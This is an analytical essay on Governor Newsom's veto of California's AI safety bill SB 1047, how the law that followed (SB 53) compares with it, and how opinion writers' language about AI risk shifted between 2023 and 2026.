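Wiener's complaint about timing was better. He said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while legislators could still amend the bill. The bill had included a threshold based on computing power since February, which gave Newsom nearly seven months to object to it.

### Which arguments from the op-eds he used

Newsom's reasoning is closest to that of Ng, who wanted lawmakers to regulate applications, and Lofgren, who wanted them to rely on empirical data. Last had used a count of leading Californian companies to argue that companies would stay, and Newsom cited the same count to show how much the state had to protect.

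In his veto message, Newsom did not mention liability, open source or the shutdown requirement. He therefore did not address either of the main objections in Li's op-ed, though he chose her to help lead the expert group. He also did not mention start-ups, China or companies leaving the state. Earlier in September he had worried publicly about the bill's "chilling effect", but in the message he expressed only a general concern for innovation.

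Perhaps Newsom thought Wiener's August amendments had dealt with the other complaints. He may also have preferred not to be seen protecting large companies from lawsuits. In a Lawfare discussion with Ball and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, the questioner described liability as the core of the bill and "what ultimately led Newsom to veto it". Newsom's message does not confirm this, and if it is true, he left out his most important reason.

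### Does the danger of small models justify a veto?

Critics quickly pointed out that if large and small models are both dangerous, the bill's coverage of only large ones was a reason for a wider law rather than a veto. Lovely asked in Jacobin whether Newsom's point was that "we shouldn't regulate either". Transformer called the reasoning "nonsensical", because a broader law would have had even less chance of passing.

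The bill's incomplete coverage could justify Newsom's veto only if a partial law would be worse than none. His remark about false security might support that claim, but only under some assumptions. Suppose large models account for 80 percent of the risk of catastrophe and the bill would halve that share, cutting the total by 40 percent. Complacency would then have to triple the risk from small models to cancel the benefit. If large models accounted for only 10 percent of the risk, the bill would cut the total by 5 percent, and a rise of about 6 percent in the risk from small models would cancel the benefit. These figures are invented, but they show that Newsom's argument depends on most of the danger coming from small models, and he wrote only that such models "may emerge".

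Newsom's position is easier to defend if he is read as objecting to how the bill chose which models to cover. On that reading, he wanted a different measure, and adding small models to the bill would not have satisfied him. Similarly, a city that inspects only restaurants that cost more than $1 million to build is wasting its inspectors' time if building cost has little to do with food poisoning. It should choose restaurants by the food they serve, but it need not inspect every restaurant in the same way.

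This defense is coherent, but it works only if size is a bad measure of danger, and in 2024 size was probably the best measure available before a model was tested. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended that lawmakers be able to revise or replace them. Newsom could have asked Wiener for such a provision in the spring.

### What commentators thought the veto decided

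The bill's opponents mostly treated the veto as a judgment on the bill. Ng opened his letter, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, with "We won!" and called the bill's requirements "security theater" that would have raised costs without making anyone safer. He approvingly quoted Newsom's line about empirical analysis but left out Newsom's concession that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He also celebrated the veto as a narrow escape for open source, which Newsom had not mentioned.

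Greenhut, who works for the R Street Institute, praised Newsom for protecting an important industry. He thought the bill would have let the state dictate "the specifics of model development" although regulators were unlikely to have the expertise. He cited Jim Wood, an Assembly member who admitted knowing very little about AI but said he would rather do something wrong than have nobody do anything. Wood's remark helps critics of the legislature, but Greenhut's description of the bill is wrong, because SB 1047 let developers write their own safety protocols and choose their own tests.

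According to Greenhut, a Southern California News Group editorial contrasted SB 1047 with the AI bills Newsom had signed, which it said addressed real problems rather than imaginary ones. Newsom himself had refused to call the problems SB 1047 addressed imaginary. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* was just as critical of the bill, but it also criticized some of its opponents and was more pessimistic about what would follow.

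Lovely and Transformer attributed the veto to the power of investors and donors. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that the bill's "death knell" had probably come from Pelosi's statement, after a campaign by investors whose lobbyists had close ties to Newsom. Transformer argued that Newsom, who had presidential ambitions, could not risk alienating rich donors. The Future of Life Institute thought the veto would reinforce companies' belief that they were accountable to nobody.

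Both sides accept part of this account. Ng publicly thanked the people who had helped defeat the bill, including the investors Marc Andreessen, Roelof Botha and Martin Casado, and Garry Tan, who had organized Y Combinator's opposition. Greenhut agreed that the veto was a win for technology companies but did not think lobbying was the main explanation.

Whether investors changed Newsom's mind or he already agreed with them remains in dispute. Transformer and Lovely relied partly on the weakness of his stated reasons, but politicians often give poor reasons for things they sincerely believe. A governor who thinks an industry is vital to his state may need little persuading. His promise of more regulation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he was simply doing what the industry wanted, though he could make that promise without acting on it.

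Transformer also overstated its case. It called Li's warning about open source false because the bill had "explicit carve outs" for open models, but the wording was ambiguous when she wrote. It also called SB 1047 "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term", which proved wrong exactly a year later.

### Disagreement about what to regulate next

Other commentators focused more on the kind of regulation Newsom had chosen. Strange Loop Canon, a newsletter, thought he was comfortable with regulating early but worried about regulating a model's general capabilities instead of its uses.

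Ball thought Newsom was wise to veto a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew", and pointed out that one of its major provisions, a requirement that data centers check who their customers were, had hardly been debated in public. But he feared that rules on uses would be worse. He argued that lawmakers tend to define "high stakes" so broadly that it covers almost everything valuable, noting that America's official list of critical infrastructure includes casinos and ballparks. Businesses might have to file an assessment every time they tried something new with AI. California already made would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI.

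Ng and Ball both welcomed the veto but disagreed about whether lawmakers should regulate AI applications next. Ball suggested that the two sides break SB 1047 into smaller pieces and look for agreement on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency.

Current Affairs' *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer* answered the complaint that it was too early to regulate by arguing that uncertainty about how much damage AI might do was a reason to regulate too much rather than too little. It said the chance of an engineered virus wiping out civilization should be as near to zero as possible, even if companies then took five years to do work they could have done in one. This is a serious argument about extreme risks, and it doesn't require catastrophe to be likely. But a four-year delay can also harm people if the work is a new medicine, and SB 1047 would not have brought the risk anywhere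 near zero. The bill had a stronger case than this because it demanded much less than a four-year delay.

The opinion column in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, took nearly the opposite view of uncertainty, arguing that legislation should rest on "actual or imminent harms, not conjecture." Like the Financial Times editorial board, it preferred national rules. Yet it ended by suggesting that California might have to lead, because the Trump administration was less likely than its predecessor to deal with large-scale risks.

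Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote the most practical of the responses, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They advised both sides to give details that hardly anyone on the opinion pages had given. They said opponents of regulation should explain how severe, likely and imminent they expected the harms to be, and supporters should explain how far they were willing to restrict model development.

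They also wanted future laws to keep the bill's "trust but verify" approach, in which companies write their own safety plans and outsiders check them. Since negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care, they thought the next debate should focus more on standards for meeting that duty than on whether to impose liability. They considered independent audits a neglected part of the bill that could help develop those standards.

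### The expert report

Newsom's expert group published its report in June 2025. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Communications of the ACM lists Li and Chayes among SB 1047's opponents. But the group sent its draft to reviewers from both sides, including Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, and Stoica, who had opposed it. Klaus was on the writing team, and "trust but verify" became the report's motto.

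The group took no position on any particular bill, but many opponents of SB 1047 had hoped for a different position on evidence. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that lawmakers could rely on modeling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as on harms that had already happened. They observed that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. The experts Newsom had chosen thus rejected the narrow reading of "empirical", under which a state must wait until people have been harmed before it acts.

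They were more cautious about the size of the risk, noting that experts disagreed about its probability. They advised lawmakers to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This is close to SB 1047's exception for information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

Much of the group's evidence that the danger had grown since the veto came from safety documents that companies had published voluntarily. SB 1047 would have required safety testing. The group proposed more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and an incident-reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

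### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener turned many of these ideas into SB 53. The Senate passed it by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the general design of SB 1047 but removes most of what companies had fought:

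| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
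| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers working on critical harm | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
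| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept CalCompute in much the same form but dropped the requirement that data centers check their customers, a rule Ball had thought deserved more debate.

SB 53's definition of harm is narrower than it appears in the table. It counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to plan and direct an attack on a power grid, causing a blackout that did $600 million in damage, the event would not meet this definition, although SB 1047 covered it.

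SB 53 also does not require independent checks of companies' claims, though the expert group had stressed the importance of such checks. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any.

SB 53 is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's reasons for the earlier veto. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, exempts developers with smaller revenues from its main duties, and does not distinguish between high-risk and low-risk settings. If a law about large models gives the public a false sense of security, SB 53 should do so as well. The legislature admitted in its findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and might then require another law. From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. This partly meets Newsom's demand for adaptability, but only legislators can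 adopt the updates.

Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), he praised the law for strengthening the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. The simplest explanation is that model size had never been decisive, and that he objected more to what SB 1047 would have made companies do and pay. A more generous explanation, which may also be true, is that a disclosure law needs less evidence behind it than a law that can block a release, and that he had better evidence by 2025.

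### Was Lin right?

Lin's most important prediction was wrong. He expected a veto to signal that no regulation was acceptable, probably until catastrophic harm occurred, but Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, without any such catastrophe. Ball read the veto message more accurately, writing the day after it appeared that there would "without a doubt" be another chapter. SB 53 includes two of the three measures he had suggested, whistleblower protection and transparency.

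Lin erred by considering mainly what the companies wanted. Newsom had promised in writing to find another approach, and Wiener and his allies had not given up. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as SB 53's sponsors, and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the law as the end of a multi-year campaign.

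He was closer to the truth about the companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said his company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table", but Anthropic had already given SB 1047 qualified support. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). That praise is not evidence that Meta helped write the law. The opponents who clearly did help were Li and Chayes, who contributed because Newsom asked them to.

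Nobody can know whether companies would have helped repair SB 1047 if Newsom had signed it. Later efforts in Washington to override state AI laws suggest that they could have sought a federal override instead, which Lin did not consider. Lin wrote that under SB 1047, companies would set out their own view of reasonable safety and the government would make sure they did what they said. That description fits SB 53 very well, but SB 1047 went further by requiring reasonable care and banning some releases.

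The veto therefore delayed regulation by about a year and made it much weaker. Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly count the loss of the liability provisions against the veto. Opponents can reply that they had always objected to those provisions, and that California got a law large companies could accept.

Other states have since taken up some of the provisions California dropped. When the expert group wrote its report, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that combined published safety plans with yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline SB 1047 set. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

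An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as SB 1047 would have. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the law is the first in the country to do so. The requirement starts in 2028, two years later than it would have under SB 1047.

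## Did the fight change how columnists write about AI risk?

The fight over SB 1047 probably affected how people wrote about state AI laws for a year or so, but had little other effect on opinion writing. Its influence is easier to find in later laws, which include several of the bill's provisions. Writers described the dangers of AI differently in August 2024 than in the spring of 2023, but most of the new wording was older than the August op-eds. Talk of extinction returned in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with California.

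### The words of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers warned of "loss of control of our civilization" and of nonhuman minds that might replace us. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

The letter's main text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs, and its demands included audits, watermarks and "liability for AI-caused harm". So the idea of making developers pay for harm had been proposed publicly almost a year before Wiener introduced his bill.

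"Extinction" became the headline word two months later. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no mechanism, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. Kevin Roose (2023) reported the statement for The New York Times in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* and called the danger "an existential threat to humanity". An existential risk, in this sense, is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

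The signers later split over SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton and Hendrycks supported it, while Altman's and Hassabis's companies opposed it. By the summer of 2024, you could infer little about someone's view of the bill from the fact that they took extinction seriously, and its supporters needed other arguments.

### Six words in seven articles

The table shows which of six terms appeared in seven prominent articles from 2024. It counts every form of a word, so "liable" counts as "liability", and leaves out headlines and the bill's official name.

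| Article | Position | Extinction or existential | Catastrophe | Liability | Innovation | Open source | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen, May | Against the safety movement | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Li, 6 August | Against the bill | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last, 8 August | For | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lekas, 8 August | Against | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
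| Bengio, 15 August | For | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Los Angeles Times, 22 August | For | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, quoting opponents |
| Ng in TIME, 29 August | Against | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This set is small and hand-picked, so it cannot show how often columnists in general used these words. Even if the seven pieces were a random sample, finding "existential" in one of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.4 to 58 percent. Columnists can also express an idea without using the word for it. Cowen never writes "extinction", but he describes the fear that AI could "vanquish us all".

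"Innovation" is the only term that appears in all seven articles. Only the three computer scientists, Li, Bengio and Ng, mention open source. "Existential" appears once, in Cowen's article, where he describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's ideas to report their decline.

Only two of the articles use the word "catastrophe", and both support the bill. Opponents mostly avoided describing the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Li's article, the best-known one against SB 1047, mentions no weapon, epidemic or attack on infrastructure, so someone who read only that article would not have learned what the bill was for. Lekas wrote of "misuse" and gave predictive policing as his example of a harm worth regulating.

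None of the seven used "critical harm", the bill's own term. The Los Angeles Times board came closest with "catastrophic harm".

### How supporters restated the danger

Bengio is the best test of whether supporters changed their language, because he signed both 2023 texts. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the research institute he founded, confirms that he signed the first. Seventeen months later, in Fortune, he defended SB 1047 as a "bare minimum" against "foreseeable risks" and compared AI to medicines, aircraft and electrical appliances. He came closest to the language of 2023 when he said that today's choices would have "profound consequences for current and future generations".

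A man who had warned of human extinction was now arguing much like an advocate of building codes. His views may not have changed along with his wording, since someone who fears extinction can also support safety tests for smaller disasters, especially if the same tests might detect the risk of a larger one.

He also had practical reasons to write this way. Wiener, whose office helped place the op-ed, had just told Lofgren that extinction was not the bill's subject. Bengio was replying to Li, who had not mentioned extinction either. Raising it would have helped the opponents, who were already describing the bill as the work of people obsessed with doomsday.

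Supporters' demands changed more clearly than their fears. The signers of the pause letter wanted rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase borrowed from the standard for a criminal conviction. SB 1047 initially used the phrase "reasonably exclude", but its final version used "reasonable care", the standard that applies to drivers and shopkeepers.

Both sides also called the dangers they cared about foreseeable, because the word suggests that a danger is ordinary enough to regulate. Bengio used it for the risks of the most advanced models, and Last wrote of "foreseen risks". Lekas thought the foreseeable harms were ones like biased policing, and that the bill failed because it targeted something else.

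### How opponents restated it

In August, Ng called the worries behind the bill "fear-mongering". The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Yann LeCun called the bill's premise a "completely hypothetical science fiction scenario", and that Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, thought it "highly unlikely" that AI models would become Skynet, the murderous computer network in *The Terminator*.

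This vocabulary was at least a year old. In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson (2023) complained in *Let’s All Calm Down About AI’s ‘Extinction Risk’* that talk of rogue AI had overshadowed more pressing problems. The Daily Herald in Everett, Washington, ran the column as *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself*, and in that version Olson urged readers to resist "the distractions of science fiction". That August, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender (2023) drew the contrast between real and imaginary harms that Lofgren later pressed on Wiener.

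Olson and Bender wanted more scrutiny of AI companies. Olson argued that warnings of extinction made the companies' products look powerful while drawing attention away from laws that might hurt their business, such as the European Union's AI Act. A year later, investors and trade groups used nearly the same language as these critics to argue against a bill that many AI companies disliked.

In April 2024, Dean Ball described SB 1047 as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law" in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill* (2024). He thought the bill was meant to satisfy a small group who believed that the spread of AI was "an existential risk to humanity".

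In 2023, signers of the extinction statement and the reporters covering them used the word "existential" as a warning. In the debate over SB 1047, opponents often used it to criticize the bill's supporters. Not every opponent used it mockingly, though. James Broughel objected in Forbes that the bill might do little about existential risks, a complaint that it was too weak for its purpose.

### Cowen's explanation

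Before most of the op-eds had appeared, Tyler Cowen gave a different account of the change in mood. "May 2024 will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died," he wrote in a Bloomberg column that The Irish Times reprinted. He did not attribute the change to SB 1047, which he mentioned, without naming it, as one of the state bills standing in the way of AI development.

Cowen's first reason was federal policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and his AI working group had just issued a plan that offered federal money for research and stressed staying ahead of China. Cowen concluded that lawmakers preferred the risks of American AI to the risks of Chinese AI without an American rival. His second reason was competition, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released better models that spring.

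He then looked for signs that informed people expected a disaster and found few. Stock markets were at record highs. Leading scientists were not publishing models in *Science* or *Nature* that predicted the end of the world. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the pause letter, had recently forecast that AI would raise world output only modestly. Bostrom, who had done much to spread the idea of existential risk, had published a more optimistic book, and his institute at Oxford had closed.

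Some of Cowen's evidence is weak. An investor who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may still buy shares to profit if it doesn't happen. Acemoglu's paper was about economic growth, and a technology that adds little to output could still help someone make a weapon. The institute closed for reasons Cowen himself called unknown. His evidence about Washington is much stronger, because a senator's published plan shows directly what the senator wants.

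Cowen also described the California bill inaccurately. He wrote that it "would require pre-approval for advanced systems", but under both the May version and later ones, developers judged their own models and did not need an agency's approval to release them.

The column's date matters more here than its accuracy. If the safety movement had lost its influence by May, the exchange between Li and Bengio in August cannot have caused the loss. Opponents agreed with this chronology at the time. Reason reported that August that legislators and regulators had changed their minds within six months of the bill's introduction as they caught up with the evidence, and cited Cowen in support.

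However, the column isn't fully independent of the fight. Cowen knew about the dispute when he wrote it, because his own blog, Marginal Revolution, had carried Dean Ball's attack on SB 1047 in April. He was less sweeping on the blog than in the column, writing there that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement and that safety work would continue "under many guises". Reason's version was "AI safety is dead", which omits the distinction between the movement and the work.

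### The same writers before and after

A comparison of different authors can mistake a change of author for a change of language. Following one writer over time avoids this.

Olson's view hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, and the SB 1047 fight had no visible effect on her vocabulary. Her February 2026 column, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, described "the existential risk that AI posed for humankind" as the belief on which Anthropic's founders had built the company. She called the belief an ideology and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the "high priest". She also argued that the belief was good for business, because it kept the staff united and made customers trust the company's models more. That is a more generous version of her 2023 argument, when she called talk of AI's destructive power "a masterful marketing ploy".

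Greenhut's language changed more. Soon after the Senate passed the bill in May 2024, he warned in the R Street Institute's *Ham-fisted bills threaten California’s tech leadership* that it would create another bureaucracy. He also quoted a Chamber of Progress letter about "imagined threats of machines run amok". In September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, he wrote the column that became Reason's *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*. There he began with *The Terminator*, accused legislators of trying to stop "some fictional catastrophe", and put "critical harms" in mocking quotation marks.

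By the autumn of 2025, Greenhut's columns no longer made movie references. In *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*, he called SB 1047 "a convoluted mess", compared would-be regulators to the Luddites and worried about China. His R Street Institute column on SB 53 and other new laws, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, was about trade secrets, compliance costs and paperwork.

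The subject had also changed, so this may not be a lasting effect of the fight. SB 53 required a report but could not block a release, which gave columnists little reason to write about killer robots. The bill that worried Greenhut most that autumn was about children and chatbots.

Word counts of Greenhut's SB 53 column can also mislead, because ChatGPT wrote part of it. Greenhut said in the third paragraph that ChatGPT had largely written the first two, and he ended with "words of wisdom" from the chatbot. The column's only mention of "fear of liability" is in those closing words, so ChatGPT wrote that phrase.

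### The rise and fall of "liability"

"Liability" was the word most closely tied to SB 1047. Five of the seven articles used it, and technology journalists centered their explanations on it. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, presented the bill as a choice between blaming an AI system and blaming the person who used it. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* compared this choice with 1990s lawsuits over what people posted online. Congress settled the issue with Section 230, a law that mostly protects internet companies from liability for their users' posts.

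Kelsey Piper of Vox wrote that carmakers are liable when a faulty car hurts someone, but the makers of search engines are not liable for what people do with the results. The Columbia Journalism Review took up her comparison and asked whether an AI assistant is more like a car or a search engine.

This way of writing turned a dispute about the future of humanity into a familiar question of who pays. It is the change most likely to have come from the fight itself, since Newton and Piper were both explaining this bill. But it did not last once the legal threat receded. Reed Albergotti's 2025 Semafor article on SB 53, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, does not use the word, and neither does the R Street Institute's late-2025 commentary on California's AI laws.

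The new complaint, against SB 53, was about paperwork. Albergotti cited an analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, who said the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". The opening of Greenhut's column, which ChatGPT wrote, made nearly the same point, which may have come from the trade group or from someone repeating it. SB 53 had dropped liability for catastrophes, and opponents stopped using the word "liability". That suggests they took much of their vocabulary from the current bill.

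### Terms that outlasted the veto

The term "catastrophic risk" outlasted the fight, probably because legislators kept using it. Vox described SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as three state bills on AI's "catastrophic risks", without the scare quotes or film allusions that had often accompanied the idea in 2024.

Albergotti also wrote of catastrophic risk, but he applied the older term, "existential risk", to the industry. A law meant to avert "potential catastrophic risks", he wrote, "seems like an existential risk to those who oppose it". He illustrated this with California's 1970 environmental review law, CEQA, which looked simple when Ronald Reagan signed it and later led to long legal battles over new housing. OpenAI had warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation".

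The word "innovation" lasted best, unsurprisingly, since using it had never required any particular view of AI. The R Street Institute warned of "the death of AI innovation by a thousand cuts" and wanted regulators to wait for "specific, concrete risks". It wrongly claimed that SB 53 lets state agencies decide whether new AI products are safe. In this commentary, "concrete" served the same purpose as "hypothetical" had in 2024, but it sounds more patient because a writer who uses it concedes that some risks will turn out to be real.

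### Extinction returns

Extinction was still a topic on the opinion pages in 2026, so the fight had not pushed it off them permanently. In January 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*, a column about a long essay by Amodei, described a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause "civilization-level damage".

Anita Chabria's columns in the Los Angeles Times show how quickly the tone could change. In December 2025, *California's first partner pushes to regulate AI* (Chabria, 2025) described how Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the governor's wife, and a group of women were looking for ways to regulate the technology. The column presented the conflict as one between mothers and rich technology companies. Four months later, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, Chabria wrote of "existential dread" in *Wipe out a 'civilization'?* and quoted the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy,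 who said that superintelligence "threatens humanity as a whole".

In her main example, a teenager trying to change a grade on the school district's computers accidentally destroys California's power grid, a harm that could have come from SB 1047's list. She seemed to expect the old objection, admitting that this sounded "awfully dire and overblown" but insisting that it wasn't. It is hard to credit the 2024 debate for any of this, because the column was plainly a reaction to a new model.

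The largest wave came in September 2026. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026) traced it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

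Within two weeks the 10 percent figure had reached lighter opinion columns. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was still worth paying into a pension and advised readers to make the most of the other 90 percent. If the figure was Hubinger's, the columnist had shortened his timeframe from ten years to about four. The same newspaper had reprinted Cowen's column declaring the safety movement dead 28 months earlier.

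The counterarguments returned as well. Philip Ball, a British science writer unrelated to the SB 1047 debate, restated Olson's 2023 case in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). In Prospect, his *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blamed the AI industry for imposing the story of extinction on everyone else. Kyle Taylor's *If AI Could End Humanity, Why Aren't We Acting Like It?* (2026) answered the charge of science fiction in advance, stressing that the warnings came from "the people who actually built these systems".

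Other writers tried to separate the two vocabularies or use both. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguished "AI safety" from "AI doom", much as Cowen had distinguished the work from the movement. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argued that AI risked many "catastrophic harms" whether or not it led to extinction. In its 2024 response to the veto, the magazine had written about engineered viruses, cyberattacks and "safety guardrails".

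### Did the fight cause any of this?

If the fight over SB 1047 changed how columnists wrote about AI risk, the new wording should have appeared after the fight began and remained in use. It should also have been more common among columnists who followed the fight than among those who did not.

Publication dates are fairly strong evidence against a large effect, and they are more reliable here than word counts. Olson had dismissed extinction as science fiction eight months before Wiener introduced the bill. Supporters' talk of bounded harms is harder to date. The bill's definitions gave them those terms in February 2024, so the bill may well have changed their wording, but that could have happened without the public quarrel in August.

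Amodei offered another explanation in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote that some of the "least sensible voices" had dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024. He thought their language, "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", had made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians cared more about AI's opportunities than its risks. This fits the order of events, since Olson's column came a week after the extinction statement. But Amodei calls it an impression. He had also signed the extinction statement himself, and he runs a company that benefits if readers regard him as one of the sensible voices.

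Cowen's and Amodei's explanations are compatible, since Washington's interest in competing with China could have weakened the safety movement while the movement's own rhetoric was putting people off. Neither explains why columnists returned to the subject of extinction in 2026. New models and warnings from inside the AI companies are a much better explanation, and they had little to do with state legislation.

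*Method, Mind, and Morality*, a paper from August 2026, notes that research on AI discourse at scale "remains relatively small". It also describes an analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT was released.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) is the most useful of these studies for the earlier period. It used software to label passages by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk, and compared articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It concluded that coverage had become more focused on risk, more alarmist, or both. References to "AI risks" that didn't explain what the risks were also became more common. So ChatGPT had already shifted coverage before SB 1047 existed, toward the vagueness that the bill's definitions later tried to remove.

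*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares 12,385 articles on AI risks by country and political leaning. The articles come from six countries, and nearly two-thirds are American. The study does not separate opinion pieces about SB 1047 from other articles. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) also examines how coverage of AI's harms varies with a publication's politics. Neither study can show whether SB 1047 changed the language writers use about AI risk.

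Researchers could test this properly by comparing AI columns from before and after the bill. If the share that mention existential risk had fallen from 40 percent to 25 percent, they would need about 150 columns from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The columns should come from a fixed list of writers, such as Roose, Piper and the California political columnist Dan Walters, so that a change of authors is not mistaken for a change in language. The researchers would also need a comparison group, perhaps columnists in Britain and Ireland who never wrote about SB 1047. If that group's wording changed by the same amount at the same time, the fight over the bill was probably not the cause.
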